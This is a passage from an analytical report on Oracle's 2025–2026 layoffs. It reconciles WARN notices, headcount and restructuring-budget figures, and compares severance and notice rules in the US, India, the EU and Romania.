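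It is less certain whether employees received this pay in addition to severance, because Oracle reportedly counted notice pay toward severance in March. For someone with 12 years' service who earns $3,000 a week, notice pay is about $25,700 and severance is $45,000. The total would be about $70,700 if Oracle paid both in full, but only $45,000 if it counted the notice pay toward severance.

An employer cannot easily use severance to make up for a missing notice. The federal law lets it subtract from what it owes any wages paid during the notice period and any voluntary, unconditional payments it had no legal duty to make, according to CalChamber's *Penalties for Violating the WARN Act*. Oracle's severance was conditional because people had to sign an agreement to receive it.

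For H-1B visa holders in Washington, the later separation date also moved the usual 60-day deadline for finding a new sponsor from 13 November to about 12 January 2027.

### Notices in other states

The 359 jobs are only those in Washington, and the same round also cut jobs in other parts of the United States, India and elsewhere. Notices from earlier rounds show how much even a count across several states can miss. The figures below come from US WARN layoff notices, except for the 539 jobs in Kansas City, Missouri, which Pennic reported.

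| Round | Washington | California | New York | Missouri | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 161 | 289 | | | 450 |
| September and October 2025 | 105 | 259 | | | 364 |
| March and April 2026 | 475 | 702 | 62 | 539 | 1,778 |

These notices cover about 2,600 jobs, in a fiscal year when Oracle's worldwide headcount fell by about 21,000. The numbers differ partly because most of Oracle's employees work outside the United States, where American notice laws do not apply. The notices also missed some cuts within the country. In September 2025, notices confirmed cuts in Washington and California, but ITPro found signs in dismissed employees' posts that the layoffs reached well beyond those two states.

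The rounds of November 2024 and March 2025 barely appear in the records. US WARN layoff notices has no Oracle America filing from any state between October 2023 and April 2025. It has none from Texas in any year, although Oracle's headquarters is in Austin. A company can lay off hundreds of people at a large site without reaching the federal thresholds, so Oracle may not have had to report many of these cuts.

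Trackers can also miss notices. The 539 Kansas City jobs are absent from the Oracle America list, perhaps because Oracle filed the notice under another subsidiary, such as the former Cerner. A search under one company name can therefore undercount the layoffs.

Oracle sometimes reports very small layoffs. In October 2025, it notified California that it was cutting one job in Alameda County and four more in San Mateo County. These cuts were probably additions to the larger layoffs of the previous month.

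The rules also affect how long people stay employed. Oracle announced its spring layoffs everywhere at about the same time, but its notices gave a separation date of 1 June 2026 in Washington and California and 1 July in New York. New York staff therefore stayed employed a month longer.

A notice can also overstate job losses. It records planned layoffs, and some employees find another position at the company before their separation date, as Washington's chief labor economist, Anneliese Vance-Sherman, explained in *Seattle's smaller tech layoffs are adding up* (Clarridge, 2026). Oracle planned to let 359 people go in November, but the number who left could be slightly lower.

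### Oracle's Washington layoffs since August 2025

News reports put the layoffs at 161 jobs in August 2025, 101 in September 2025, 491 in March 2026 and 359 in September 2026, a total of 1,112 in 13 months.

Before the latest round, The Seattle Times counted 741 layoffs in state filings between August and March (Halverson, 2026, *Oracle Laid Off 741 Seattle Employees in One Year. It’s Blaming AI*). The first three numbers above add up to 753, which is 12 more.

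Two corrections explain the whole difference. Oracle filed a notice for four Seattle jobs on 1 October 2025, which Layoff Tracker also records. Those jobs ended on 3 November, the same day as the 101 in the September notice. For the March layoff, US WARN layoff notices gives 475 jobs instead of 491. With both corrections, the total is 741 (161 + 101 + 4 + 475).

| Notice | Jobs as first reported | Adjusted count | Separation date |
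|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 161 | 161 | 13 October 2025 |
| September 2025 | 101 | 101 | 3 November 2025 |
| October 2025 | | 4 | 3 November 2025 |
| March 2026 | 491 | 475 | 1 June 2026 |
| September 2026 | 359 | 359 | 13 November 2026 |
| Total | 1,112 | 1,100 | |

Oracle probably replaced its March notice with a corrected one. The tracker WARN Firehose (2026) lists both versions for the same week, 491 jobs at "Oracle America" and 475 at "Oracle", with one under professional services and the other under information technology. It adds them together, so its total for all Washington employers that week is 1,285 jobs, when the real number was about 800. If the two notices had covered separate layoffs, the Seattle Times would have found more than 1,200 Oracle job cuts in the state filings by March, not 741.

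The correction also lowers the total for 2026. Clarridge counts 850 Oracle layoffs in Washington for the year, the sum of 491 and 359. With the corrected March figure of 475, the total would be 834.

GeekWire, citing LinkedIn, reported that Oracle had more than 4,000 employees in the Seattle region in mid-August 2025 and more than 3,800 in early September. If the number was about 3,900, the 359 jobs cut in September 2026 were about 9 percent of the mid-2025 staff, and all 1,100 layoffs were about 28 percent.

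By September 2026 the local staff was probably smaller. If Oracle had hired nobody and nobody had resigned, the first 741 layoffs would have left about 3,160 people, and the September cut would have removed 11 percent of them. This is only a rough estimate, because employees come and go and Oracle was advertising 235 jobs in Seattle in August 2025.

These percentages are also rough because LinkedIn's figures depend on people updating their profiles, and those who lose a job may wait to do so. The figures cover only the Seattle region, while the notices include remote staff elsewhere in the state.

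The 741 layoffs up to March equal 19 percent of Oracle's estimated Seattle staff, while the company's worldwide headcount fell by 13 percent over the fiscal year. These figures do not show that Oracle cut Seattle harder than the rest of the company, because only the worldwide figure is net of hiring.

### The Seattle technology job market in 2026

Oracle's former staff were entering a crowded job market. By 21 September, Clarridge had counted at least 20 publicly announced layoff rounds affecting Seattle-area workers that year. Amazon had cut nearly 2,200 Washington jobs in its largest round, Meta 1,395 and Microsoft 605. The game studio Bungie had cut 292, the freight company Expeditors about 230 and the travel company Expedia 162.

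Other companies made many smaller cuts in the weeks around Oracle's announcement. Since early August, Amazon had cut another 121 jobs, Qualtrics 117, Uber 93, Zillow 91, T-Mobile 77, TikTok 75, Salesforce 59 and Google 52. A cloud engineer laid off by Oracle might be competing for the same openings as people from several of these companies.

The layoffs continued after September, but not every new notice meant a new round. The approximately 95 Washington job cuts that Amazon reported in early November were part of layoffs it had already announced in its retail business, according to *Filing* (Bishop, 2026).

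Layoff notices in King County, which includes Seattle, and other counties covered 9,027 workers between the start of the year and 18 August. Three-quarters of them (6,766) worked in the information sector, which includes software. Yet King County had only 800 fewer information jobs in July than a year earlier, and its total employment grew by 6,700.

The layoff notices and the employment figure conflict less than they appear to, because the notices count people due to leave, while the employment figure also includes new hires. Some of the announced layoffs had not yet taken effect in July, and the notices covered a wider area. Companies were evidently still hiring, but not enough to make the sector grow.

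Vance-Sherman said Washington's information employment fell in 2022 and 2023 and has stayed roughly flat since, with new hires about matching departures. That is unusual for a sector that had grown quickly for years. King County's unemployment rate was 4.9 percent in July, compared with 4.5 percent statewide.

Private data also point to slow hiring. More than 11,000 technology workers in Washington lost their jobs between May 2025 and April 2026, more than in any state except California, according to figures from the research company Revelio Labs reported in *Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country* (Nickelsburg, 2026). Revelio's chief economist, Lisa Simon, said that many times more people were still working in technology than losing their jobs. She thought the fall in hiring mattered more than the rise in layoffs.

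In the spring, Amazon still had more job openings than any other company in the state, despite its layoffs, while Microsoft's openings had fallen by 46 percent in a month. Simon could not tell from the data whether AI was causing the layoffs. She thought companies were cutting staff or not hiring because they expected AI tools to make people more productive, though most of those gains had not yet appeared.

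## How many people Oracle cut worldwide

The only firm worldwide figure is Oracle's headcount, the number of full-time employees on a given date, which it publishes once a year. The table compares Oracle's latest count with the previous one. The 2025 regional split comes from StartupTalky's *Oracle Cuts Thousands of Jobs in 6 AM Email Shock*.

| | 31 May 2025 | 31 May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
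| United States | 58,000 | 49,000 | −9,000 (−16%) |
| Other countries | 104,000 | 92,000 | −12,000 (−12%) |
| Total | 162,000 | 141,000 | −21,000 (−13%) |

If Oracle rounds to the nearest thousand, the actual decline was between 20,000 and 22,000. Official layoff notices covered about 2,600 US jobs that year, less than a third of the US decline. The rest must have come from layoffs not listed in any notice and from people who left for other reasons and were not replaced.

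### Why 21,000 is not the number of layoffs

A company's headcount changes for several reasons at once:

*closing headcount = opening headcount + hires + staff gained in acquisitions − layoffs − resignations − retirements − staff in units sold*

Oracle gives its headcount at the start and end of the period but not how many people it hired or how many left, so outsiders cannot work out how many it laid off. Very different numbers of layoffs could produce the same fall of 21,000. The examples below are invented and leave out acquisitions and sales of units.

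| Hires | Resignations and retirements | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 21,000 |
| 5,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| 13,000 | 5,000 | 29,000 |

Oracle was hiring for much of the year, which would put the number of layoffs above 21,000. Resignations and retirements would lower it, and there may have been many. Oracle's employees have been there for about eight years on average. If the company's size were stable and people left at a constant rate, that would mean about one in eight leaves each year, or 20,000 of Oracle's 162,000. Acquisitions and past layoffs distort this estimate, but it suggests that Oracle could have shrunk considerably just by not filling vacancies.

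Most of the about 1,200 people covered by the spring notices in Washington, California and New York had a separation date of 1 June 2026 or later, just after the fiscal year ended. If Oracle counted everyone who was still legally employed, the 141,000 includes them, and their departures will reduce the headcount only in fiscal 2027.

Some news outlets reported the net fall in Oracle's workforce as a count of layoffs. Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* called it "a more concrete number of people who had lost their jobs". The headline of Stan (2026), *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, SEC filing blames AI*, also treated it as a count of job cuts. A Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail more carefully described it as a decline in the workforce.

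People Matters correctly labeled the 21,000 a net reduction, but suggested that India may have accounted for more than half of it by comparing it with an outside estimate of 12,000 layoffs there, which is a gross figure. Oracle's headcount outside the United States fell by only about 12,000, so India's could have fallen by that much only if the combined headcount in the other non-U.S. countries had not changed.

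### Estimates of the September round

The Pioneer collected three worldwide figures on 15 September, the day after the emails. Business Today reported that more than 3,000 people had been affected so far. Moneycontrol reported internal estimates of 7,000 to 10,000. It also reported that Oracle's global headcount had dropped by at least 5,000 to 6,000 over the weekend.

It is unclear how Business Today arrived at its figure of "more than 3,000". The press gave the same estimate for the layoffs of August and September 2025, so the number may come from older coverage, though it could equally be a coincidence. Even if the figure is new, it is probably too low for the whole round. Current and former employees put the cuts in India alone at 2,000 to 2,500, according to The New Indian Express' *Oracle India layoffs may affect up to 2,500 employees* (2026). Adding the 359 jobs in Washington gives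 about 2,400 to 2,900, before counting any other US state or country.

The range of 7,000 to 10,000 job cuts is a forecast made before the layoffs. Moneycontrol Hindi's *Oracle Layoffs* (2026) reported on 1 September that employees were circulating it, when the date of the cuts was still undecided. The emails sent two weeks later did not confirm it.

The employees may have had good information. Oracle had asked teams and managers to lower their spending, according to Outlook Business. Someone who knew the budget targets could have estimated the number of job cuts from them. But managers can also save money without cutting jobs, and a company can spread planned cuts over several months. The range also has less support than its wide circulation implies, because People Matters took it from Moneycontrol.

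Of the three figures, only the weekend drop of 5,000 to 6,000 is described as a change in Oracle's own numbers at the time of the layoffs. The Pioneer does not name the system that showed the drop. Moneycontrol's sources may have found it the way employees did in the week of the March layoffs, when, according to DevStyler, they saw the number of users on Oracle's internal Slack fall from about 165,000 to 155,000.

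A drop in Slack users can overstate or understate layoffs. Oracle had 165,000 Slack users in March, more than its full-time employees the previous May, even though it had been cutting jobs in between. The user list therefore probably included contractors or old accounts, and deleting those would look like layoffs. But the drop would not include laid-off staff who kept their access for a while, for instance because local law required a consultation first.

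The figure could also be too low if it came from a personnel database instead. Oracle's laid-off Washington staff remained employees until 13 November, so a database of current employees might still have listed them on 14 September.

The Washington notices allow another rough estimate. In March, Oracle cut 475 jobs in the state while its Slack list shrank by about 10,000 users, or about 21 for every Washington job cut. Applying the same ratio to the 359 Washington jobs cut in September gives about 7,600 worldwide. This estimate is affected by the errors in the Slack count, and it depends on the assumption that Washington bore the same share of both rounds, which nobody outside Oracle can check.

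The Pioneer mentions a fourth number, a cumulative total of close to 30,000 from employee trackers. This may not be a count of people. It could be the sum of the 21,000 for fiscal 2026 and the forecast of 7,000 to 10,000, which comes to 28,000 to 31,000. It could also come from TD Cowen's estimate from before the March layoffs, since it matches the top of that range.

These mid-September figures appear to be the latest available. Early estimates of Oracle's layoffs have been unreliable before. In April, one of the two figures Shinde found for India was at least four times the other.

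### A check against the restructuring budget

Oracle's reported restructuring costs provide a way to test the estimates of its job cuts. Oracle recorded $1.84 billion of restructuring and other expenses in fiscal 2026, or about $88,000 for each of 21,000 departures. On 11 September it added about $700 million to its restructuring plan, enough for about 8,000 departures at the same rate. The $88,000 and 8,000 figures are calculations that Oracle has not published.

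According to the notes to Oracle's accounts, $59 million of the expense was not for restructuring. The remaining $1.78 billion comes to $84,700 per departure. At that rate, $700 million would cover about 8,300 people.

The 21,000 figure is the larger problem, because Oracle pays severance to people it lays off and generally not to those who resign. If Oracle laid off 13,000 people, each layoff cost far more than $84,700, and the new money would cover fewer layoffs. If it laid off 29,000, each layoff cost less than $84,700.

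| Assumption | Cost per person | People covered by $700 million |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 layoffs in fiscal 2026 | $136,800 | 5,100 |
| 21,000 layoffs | $84,700 | 8,300 |
| 29,000 layoffs | $61,300 | 11,400 |
| US exit terms, 8 years' service, $156,000 salary | $58,700 | 11,900 |

The last row uses Oracle's severance formula instead of its accounts. An employee with eight years of service gets 11 weeks' pay, or $33,000 at the assumed salary, and 60 days' notice pay adds about $25,700. Many laid-off staff would have received less, because they had no right to 60 days' notice or because Oracle counted the notice pay toward severance. An average of $84,700 therefore looks high. Oracle may have laid off more than 21,000 people in fiscal 2026, or those it laid off may have had higher pay and longer service than in this example. Higher exit costs in countries with stronger job protection could also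 have raised the average.

The mix of countries could also change the result for September. Severance usually rises with salary, so if a larger share of the cuts were in lower-wage countries, the $700 million would cover more people.

The budget also covers contract terminations and other exit costs. The fiscal 2026 average already includes such costs, so they distort the result only if their share of the total has changed. A large contract termination in the new plan would leave less money for severance.

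Oracle had recorded $1.8 billion of its earlier $2.1 billion budget by the end of May. It had used about $2.1 billion by the time it added the $700 million, according to a later article by Moneycontrol Hindi, so hardly any of the earlier budget was left to pay for additional layoffs.

Oracle therefore recorded about $300 million between June and August, enough for about 3,500 departures at $84,700 each. Some of that may have been for job cuts in Romania. Oracle announced on 25 June that it would dismiss about 526 people there by the end of September, according to Eurofound. Those cuts are separate from the ones in the 14 September emails.

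Part of the $300 million may be for the September round. Accounting rules can require a company to record severance before telling staff, once payment is probable and the company can estimate the amount. Oracle's managers were reportedly drawing up lists of names in August. If Oracle booked some of the September severance then, the round was larger than the $700 million alone implies.

It could also have been smaller, because Oracle did not say that it would spend all the money at once. According to the filing quoted by Stanciuc, the increase was for "additional actions that we expect to take", which could include layoffs later in the year. Oracle's accounts for the quarter ending 30 November should show how much it had spent by then.

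The same method gives a plausible result for March. Oracle had recorded $982 million under the plan by 28 February, according to CRN, and $1,804 million by 31 May, so it recorded $822 million in the quarter of the March layoffs. That is about $82,000 for each of the 10,000 users who disappeared from Slack, close to the average for the year. If Oracle had cut 30,000 people that quarter, it would have spent about $27,000 on each, which seems low unless most of them worked in lower-wage countries.

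The press estimate of just over 3,000 layoffs in 2025 does not fit Oracle's accounts, because it would mean that the company spent more than $300,000 per person between June 2025 and February 2026. Contract exits and smaller, unreported cuts could explain some of that spending, but the estimate very probably missed most of the people who lost their jobs. This is another reason to treat the figure of 3,000 for September 2026 as a minimum.

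Oracle most likely cut between 5,000 and 10,000 jobs in the September round, or roughly 4 to 7 percent of its workforce. A reported drop in headcount gives the lower part of that range better direct support. The number can't be determined from the budget, because reasonable assumptions produce estimates from about 5,000 to 12,000.

### Comparison with other companies

Stanciuc writes that, measured over a single year, "no large technology company has gone deeper" than Oracle's 13 percent. The article supports this with one comparison, to Amazon, which has cut about 57,000 corporate jobs, or 16 percent of its corporate workforce, over the four years since 2022.

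Amazon's 16 percent is the share of corporate jobs it cut, excluding warehouse workers and not accounting for hiring, while Oracle's percentage is the net change in its entire full-time workforce. If Amazon replaced some of the people it dismissed, its corporate staff shrank by less than 16 percent.

Meta is a better comparison because it also publishes its total headcount, and its figures show that the claim is wrong. Meta had about 86,500 employees at the end of 2022 and about 67,300 at the end of 2023, a fall of 22 percent.

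Timing explains part of Meta's fall. Meta announced 11,000 layoffs in November 2022, but most of those people were still on the payroll at the end of December, so they weren't subtracted from its headcount until 2023. The claim would still be wrong with a different starting date, because Meta announced another 10,000 layoffs four months after the first round, and the two rounds together came to nearly a quarter of its staff.

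Uncertainty about the size of Oracle's cuts also affects layoff totals for the whole industry. Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks job cuts, had counted more than 119,800 layoffs at 196 technology companies in 2026 by late June, according to the Cyprus Mail. Published estimates for Oracle's March round alone ranged from 10,000 to 30,000. Using the highest estimate instead of the lowest would add 20,000 layoffs to an industry total, or about a sixth of the site's count.

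## The cuts in India and the rules outside the United States

Employees in India began posting about their layoffs on Tuesday, 15 September, a day after their American colleagues. The New Indian Express reported that one wrote on LinkedIn that they had received an email at 6:50 that morning describing their position as redundant. Oracle has not confirmed how many jobs it cut in India, but most published estimates are between 2,000 and 4,000.

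### Which jobs Oracle cut

Oracle's cuts in India fell most heavily on the product engineering teams, which build its software, while support and consulting lost relatively few jobs. The Pioneer attributes this to Moneycontrol, which cited unnamed sources.

Free Press Journal's *Oracle India Cuts Jobs Again; Back-Office & Product Engineering Roles Worst Hit* also cites a conflicting Economic Times report, which said that support, administering older databases and back-office cloud work were more exposed than product development. The two accounts may describe different periods, because the Free Press Journal article covers every round since April and Moneycontrol was writing about September. Moneycontrol is therefore the better guide to the September round, although it gave no figures for any team.

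Two weeks before the emails, Outlook Business reported that senior and higher-paid employees were thought to be among the most vulnerable. If managers had to meet a budget target, cutting higher-paid employees would let them reach it with fewer dismissals. But the report described a fear among staff, and no later report confirms it.

Moneycontrol reported that the Indian arm of Oracle Financial Services Software (OFSS) had no layoffs in this round, though some senior employees in its global teams lost their jobs. OFSS, which sells software to banks, is a separate company majority-owned by Oracle and listed on the Indian stock exchanges. It has to publish accounts for its own shareholders, but these cover only its own staff, so they don't show how many people Oracle dismissed elsewhere in India.

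Oracle also revoked job offers it had made to students on Indian campuses, according to a Business Today report cited by The Pioneer. The students had not started work, so they don't appear in Oracle's headcount or in any estimate of the layoffs. Some may have turned down other employers to accept Oracle's offer.

One former employee, who had resigned in the spring, told The New Indian Express that Oracle wanted to hire more contract staff and put the savings into AI and cloud infrastructure. Contract workers usually don't count as employees, so if it did, Oracle's headcount could fall further than the number of people doing its work.

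### Where the figure of 3,000 came from

The most common estimate for India, about 3,000 job cuts, was published two weeks before the emails. *Oracle layoffs in India today* (Chowdhury, 2026) attributes the figure to a 1 September report in the Economic Times and says Oracle "is cutting" the jobs, as if the layoffs had begun. *Oracle layoffs, Microsoft PIPs* (New Indian Express, 2026), published the same day, says only that about 3,000 positions "could be eliminated".

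The earliest source that other reports give for the number is the Economic Times, but they don't explain how the newspaper arrived at it. The Week's *Oracle’s fresh layoffs could hit 3,000 Indians* (2026) attributes a maximum of 3,000 to "industry estimates". Several articles put Oracle's Indian workforce at 30,000, and 3,000 is exactly a tenth of that. Someone may have calculated the number as 10% of the workforce, but no report confirms this.

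In *Oracle To Face Fresh Round Of Layoffs This Month*, Kanchwala forecast 2,000 to 3,000 cuts in India and cited Moneycontrol for two possible dates, 1 and 15 September. The forecast almost certainly concerned the round that began on 14 September. The emails in India arrived on 15 September, and Kanchwala's worldwide figure of 7,000 to 8,000 was close to the internal estimates that Moneycontrol linked to the September round. Adding the 3,000 to later estimates would therefore count the same people twice.

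*Oracle and Microsoft Link India Layoffs to AI Adoption* (2026) is an AI-written entry in an incident database run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Its summary describes the planned cuts as "realized harm", so some readers could easily have concluded that 3,000 people had already lost their jobs. But the explanation beneath the summary classifies the article as one about plausible future harm.

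After the emails went out, current and former employees estimated 2,000 to 2,500 layoffs in India. Some told The New Indian Express that the number could be 3,000 to 4,000 "during the current job cut cycle". Both ranges could be right if the cycle began before September. A Reddit user who lost a job that Tuesday said layoffs had been going on for a month.

In early September, Patel (2026), in *Oracle Plans to Cut 3,000 India Jobs*, described the planned cuts as "as many as 3,000". On 12 October, Free Press Journal's *AI Reshuffle* reported that "as many as 3,000" of those affected might be in India, but named no source. The October article more likely repeated the earlier forecast than reported a new count.

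| Published | Reported by | Job cuts in India | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Chowdhury | about 3,000 | Economic Times report |
| 1 September | The Week | up to 3,000 | industry estimates |
| 1 September | Kanchwala | 2,000–3,000 | forecast, no source given |
| 15 September | The New Indian Express | 2,000–2,500 | current and former employees |
| 15 September | The New Indian Express | 3,000–4,000 | some employees, for the whole cycle |
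| 12 October | Free Press Journal | up to 3,000 | no source given |

The range of 2,000 to 2,500 has the best support for the September round itself because it came from employees after the emails had arrived, but the evidence is still weak. Employees can see who is gone from a team or a chat channel, but they can't easily see the whole company, and the estimate appeared on the first day of the Indian layoffs. Some of these employees may also have read the forecasts.

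### How many people Oracle employs in India

Free Press Journal, citing industry reports, put Oracle's Indian workforce at about 27,000 in mid-September, down from close to 50,000 at one time. It also reported 10,000 to 12,000 cuts in April and further cuts "running into the thousands" in September. Subtracting 12,000 for April and 3,000 for September from 50,000 leaves 35,000, which is 8,000 more than the article's figure.

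Resignations could explain part of the gap. Former employees told The New Indian Express that many people were leaving because they feared being laid off. A simpler explanation is that someone subtracted the forecast of 3,000 from the widely used figure of 30,000. If so, the 27,000 isn't a separate count of Oracle's staff and can't be used to check the number of layoffs.

In the spring, Outlook Business' *Oracle Fires 12,000 in India, More Cuts Expected Within a Month* gave 30,000 as the size of a workforce that still included the people Oracle had just dismissed. In September, Chowdhury and The New Indian Express gave the same number for the staff who remained. Both counts can be roughly right only if the April cuts were small or Oracle replaced most of the people it dismissed.

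| Starting point | Before the April cuts | After 12,000 cuts | After 3,000 more | September cut as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 before April | 50,000 | 38,000 | 35,000 | 8% |
| 30,000 before April | 30,000 | 18,000 | 15,000 | 17% |
| 30,000 after April | 42,000 | 30,000 | 27,000 | 10% |

These calculations leave out hiring and resignations, and they use the high estimate for April. Madhyamam's *Oracle cuts 12,000 jobs in India, more layoffs loom* attributes that estimate to two dismissed employees, one of whom worked in human resources. That employee may have seen real figures, but company sources gave Shinde a much lower range of 2,500 to 3,000 for the same round. Subtracting that range from 30,000 gives 27,000 to 27,500, so the reported workforce of 27,000 could be the size before September.

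Oracle's annual report doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it divides the workforce only between the United States and all other countries.

### What Indian law requires

India's main law on layoffs is the Industrial Relations Code, which Parliament passed in 2020 and the government brought into force on 21 November 2025. The Code defines "retrenchment" as an employer ending a worker's job for almost any reason other than misconduct. The definition excludes some departures, such as voluntary retirement and the end of a fixed-term contract.

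Before retrenching a worker with at least a year of continuous service, an employer in India must give one month's written notice with reasons, or pay a month's wages instead. It must also notify the government and pay compensation of 15 days' average pay for each completed year of service. An email that ends someone's work the same morning can therefore be lawful if the employer pays the month's wages in place of notice.

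The Code also limits whom an employer may dismiss. Within each category of worker, the employer should ordinarily start with the most recent hire, and must record its reasons if it doesn't. If it hires again within a year, it must give the people it retrenched the chance to return. This could matter at Oracle, which Free Press Journal described as still hiring selectively in India for AI and cloud jobs, although a retrenched database administrator may not qualify for them.

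In India, factories, mines and plantations with at least 300 workers must get the government's permission to cut jobs, as well as notify it. Oracle's software offices fall outside this rule, so no Indian official had to approve the cuts.

All these protections apply only to "workers". The Code defines a worker as someone who does manual, unskilled, skilled, technical, operational, clerical or supervisory work for pay. It excludes people who work mainly as managers or administrators, and supervisors who earn more than 18,000 rupees a month (about $200).

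A software engineer who spends the day writing and testing code has a good claim to be a worker, because this is technical work and the pay limit applies only to supervisors. An engineer who mainly runs a team, approves leave and assesses performance probably isn't one. Under the law that the Code replaced, Indian courts looked at a person's main duties rather than the job title, so a "principal engineer" might or might not be a worker. Employers can dispute each person's status, and a tribunal would have to settle many cases.

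The notice to the government is the closest Indian equivalent of the WARN notice that revealed the 359 job cuts in Washington, but it is much less useful for counting layoffs. The Code doesn't require the authorities to publish it. Private software companies generally deal with state governments, so any notices of Oracle's cuts would go to Karnataka for Bengaluru and to Telangana for Hyderabad. Even a complete set of notices could leave out managers, people with less than a year's service and anyone who resigned.

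A dismissed worker can take the dispute to a government conciliation officer and then to an industrial tribunal. Unions can also pressure employers publicly. The All India IT and ITES Employees' Union criticized the pace and manner of Oracle's earlier rounds of layoffs and alleged that the company was using restructuring to justify job losses while its quarterly results were strong, according to Free Press Journal. The newspaper does not cite a union count of the layoffs or a finding by a labor department.

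### Severance in India

The only documented severance terms for India come from the March and April layoffs. Oracle offered 15 days' pay for each year of service, a month's notice pay, wages up to the termination date and payment for unused leave. Eligible staff also received gratuity, a lump sum that Indian law generally grants after five years' service. Business Today's *Oracle lays off thousands globally, India cuts may reach 12,000* (2026) also reports a top-up of two months' pay.

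For someone with eight years' service who earned 150,000 rupees a month, the 15-day payments come to about 600,000 rupees, the notice pay to 150,000 and the top-up to 300,000. The total of 1,050,000 rupees equals seven months' pay, before gratuity and unused leave. Oracle's US formula gives an employee with the same service 11 or 12 weeks' pay, depending on whether the first year earns an extra week. The Indian sum may be smaller in practice, because employers often exclude some allowances from the pay they use to calculate it.

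Business Today says the terms were reportedly open only to people who resigned voluntarily. Outlook Business describes additional compensation for voluntary exits, which could mean that only the top-up depended on resigning. The difference matters for anyone who counts as a worker, because the Code already entitles them to the 15-day payments and the month's notice. For them, the two-month top-up would be the only new money on offer.

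Resignations could also help Oracle legally, because the company could argue that the employees left voluntarily, so no retrenchment took place and it had nothing to report to the government. Employees who had already lost system access could reply that they had no real choice. A tribunal would have to look at what Oracle told them and what they would have lost by refusing to resign.

The severance terms for the September layoffs in India are less clear. The Pioneer gives the US formula in its article on the Indian layoffs, but takes it from Business Insider's documents about the US offer. Nothing shows that Oracle applied the formula in India.

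The US severance formula would give many Indian employees less than the legal minimum. A worker with 12 years' service is entitled to 180 days' pay under the Code, while the US formula gives 15 or 16 weeks, or at most 112 days. The Code's compensation is higher for anyone with four or more years' service, even before notice pay is added. Oracle could use the US formula for managers, whom the Code doesn't protect, but it would have to pay workers at least the legal minimum.

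### The European Union's rules

In the European Union, an employer planning a large layoff must talk to its staff's representatives before it makes a final decision. The Collective Redundancies Directive sets the minimum rules, and each member state writes them into its own law. *Oracle has set aside $700M more for job cuts* (Stanciuc, 2026) described this sequence two days before the September emails.

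Each member state chooses whether the directive's threshold covers dismissals over 30 days or 90 days. The 30-day threshold is 30 jobs at a workplace with 300 or more employees, and the 90-day threshold is 20 jobs at a workplace of any size. Both are far below the 500 jobs in the main US federal test.

The employer first consults the workers' representatives on ways to avoid the layoffs, reduce their number or soften their effects. It must tell them why it plans the cuts, how many people and which kinds of jobs are involved, and how it will choose whom to dismiss. The two sides must try to reach an agreement, but if the talks fail, the employer can still go ahead as long as it has consulted the representatives properly and in good time.

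The employer must also notify the public authority in writing. The dismissals cannot take effect until at least 30 days after that notice, and member states may let the authority extend the period to 60 days. The authority is supposed to use this time to look for solutions, such as retraining or jobs with other employers.

In October 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union made the consequences of failing to notify the authority more serious. As Stanciuc summarizes the ruling, the dismissals are invalid and the employer can't repair the omission afterward. A company that dismisses people first can't just send the notice late and wait another 30 days. It would have to notify the authority and then dismiss the staff again, and it might owe wages for the time in between.

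In Washington state, dismissals without notice are still valid and back pay is capped, so a company can estimate in advance what breaking the rule will cost. In the EU, the cost grows for as long as the employment continues.

Oracle's method on 14 September would be hard to use for a large layoff in an EU country. Employees there might lose their logins and stop working on the day they received an email, but Oracle would have to take other steps before sending it. If the $700 million that Oracle added to its restructuring budget covers large cuts in Europe, those jobs are likely to end weeks or months after the ones in Seattle and Bengaluru.

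### Two rounds in Romania

Romania is the best-documented European example. Oracle employs about 4,000 people there and cut roughly 400 jobs in late 2025 and 500 in June 2026, according to Stanciuc. The more exact figures are 404 and 526. Together, the cuts amount to about 23 percent of the workforce if Oracle had 4,000 employees before both rounds, or about 19 percent if 4,000 remained afterward.

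Oracle announced the second round on 25 June 2026. Hostiuc, in *Oracle Romania Set to Lay Off another 500 Employees*, wrote that the employees would go "immediately", as part of a global restructuring and a change of business model. But they had two months' notice, during which they would receive their salary without working, according to StartupCafe's *Oracle face concedieri în România* (2026), which cites the business news site Profit.ro. Like the Washington employees in September, they stopped work well before their employment ended.

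They were also due severance of three to 12 months' salary, depending on length of service. In the US, Oracle offers its newest employees four weeks' pay and caps severance at 26 weeks.

| | United States, September 2026 | India, spring 2026 | Romania, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severance | 4 to 26 weeks' pay | 15 days' pay per year, plus a reported two-month top-up | 3 to 12 months' pay |
| Notice | 60 days where a notice law applies | one month's pay | two months, paid without work |

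For the 2025 round, Eurofound gives 5 September as the announcement date and 3 November as the start of the job losses. The 59 days between them would leave enough time for the EU's 30-day period. But the entry covers Oracle's cuts worldwide, and 3 November was also the separation date in Washington state, so it may not be the date for Romania.

The announcements also don't show whether Oracle followed the full EU sequence. The 30 days start when the employer notifies the authority, which it may do before or after it speaks to the press, and consultation should begin before that notice. After the June round, Human Resources Director's *Oracle job cuts hit Romania again as AI restructuring widens* (2026) raised questions about how Oracle had communicated the redundancies. If Oracle failed to notify the authority, the October 2025 ruling would give the 526 employees grounds to challenge their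 dismissals.

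## What the cuts save and what Oracle spends on data centers

Oracle has budgeted about $2.8 billion for its restructuring plan. In fiscal 2027, it expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets. The investment bank TD Cowen estimated that the layoffs would save $8 billion to $10 billion a year, but Oracle's accounts suggest savings so far of roughly $1.7 billion a year, which is less than the increase in its annual interest bill.

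### The restructuring budget

Oracle first told investors that the plan would cost up to $1.6 billion. By mid-March 2026 it had disclosed an increase in that limit to $2.1 billion, about two weeks before it sent layoff emails on 31 March. In a filing on Friday 11 September, it raised the limit again, to about $2.8 billion. It sent another round of layoff emails the following Monday.

Oracle's accounts show that it had recorded about $1.9 billion of restructuring expense by 31 August, unless an unrelated gain hid part of the expense. Oracle recorded $1.78 billion in fiscal 2026 and another $94 million in the quarter to 31 August, under "restructuring and other" expenses, which can include unrelated costs (Oracle, 2026). Two news reports that follow Bloomberg, by Stanciuc and in Free Press Journal's *Oracle To Spend $700 Million To Expand Job Cuts*, put the amount already recorded at about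 $2.1 billion, probably because they mistook the old ceiling for the amount recorded.

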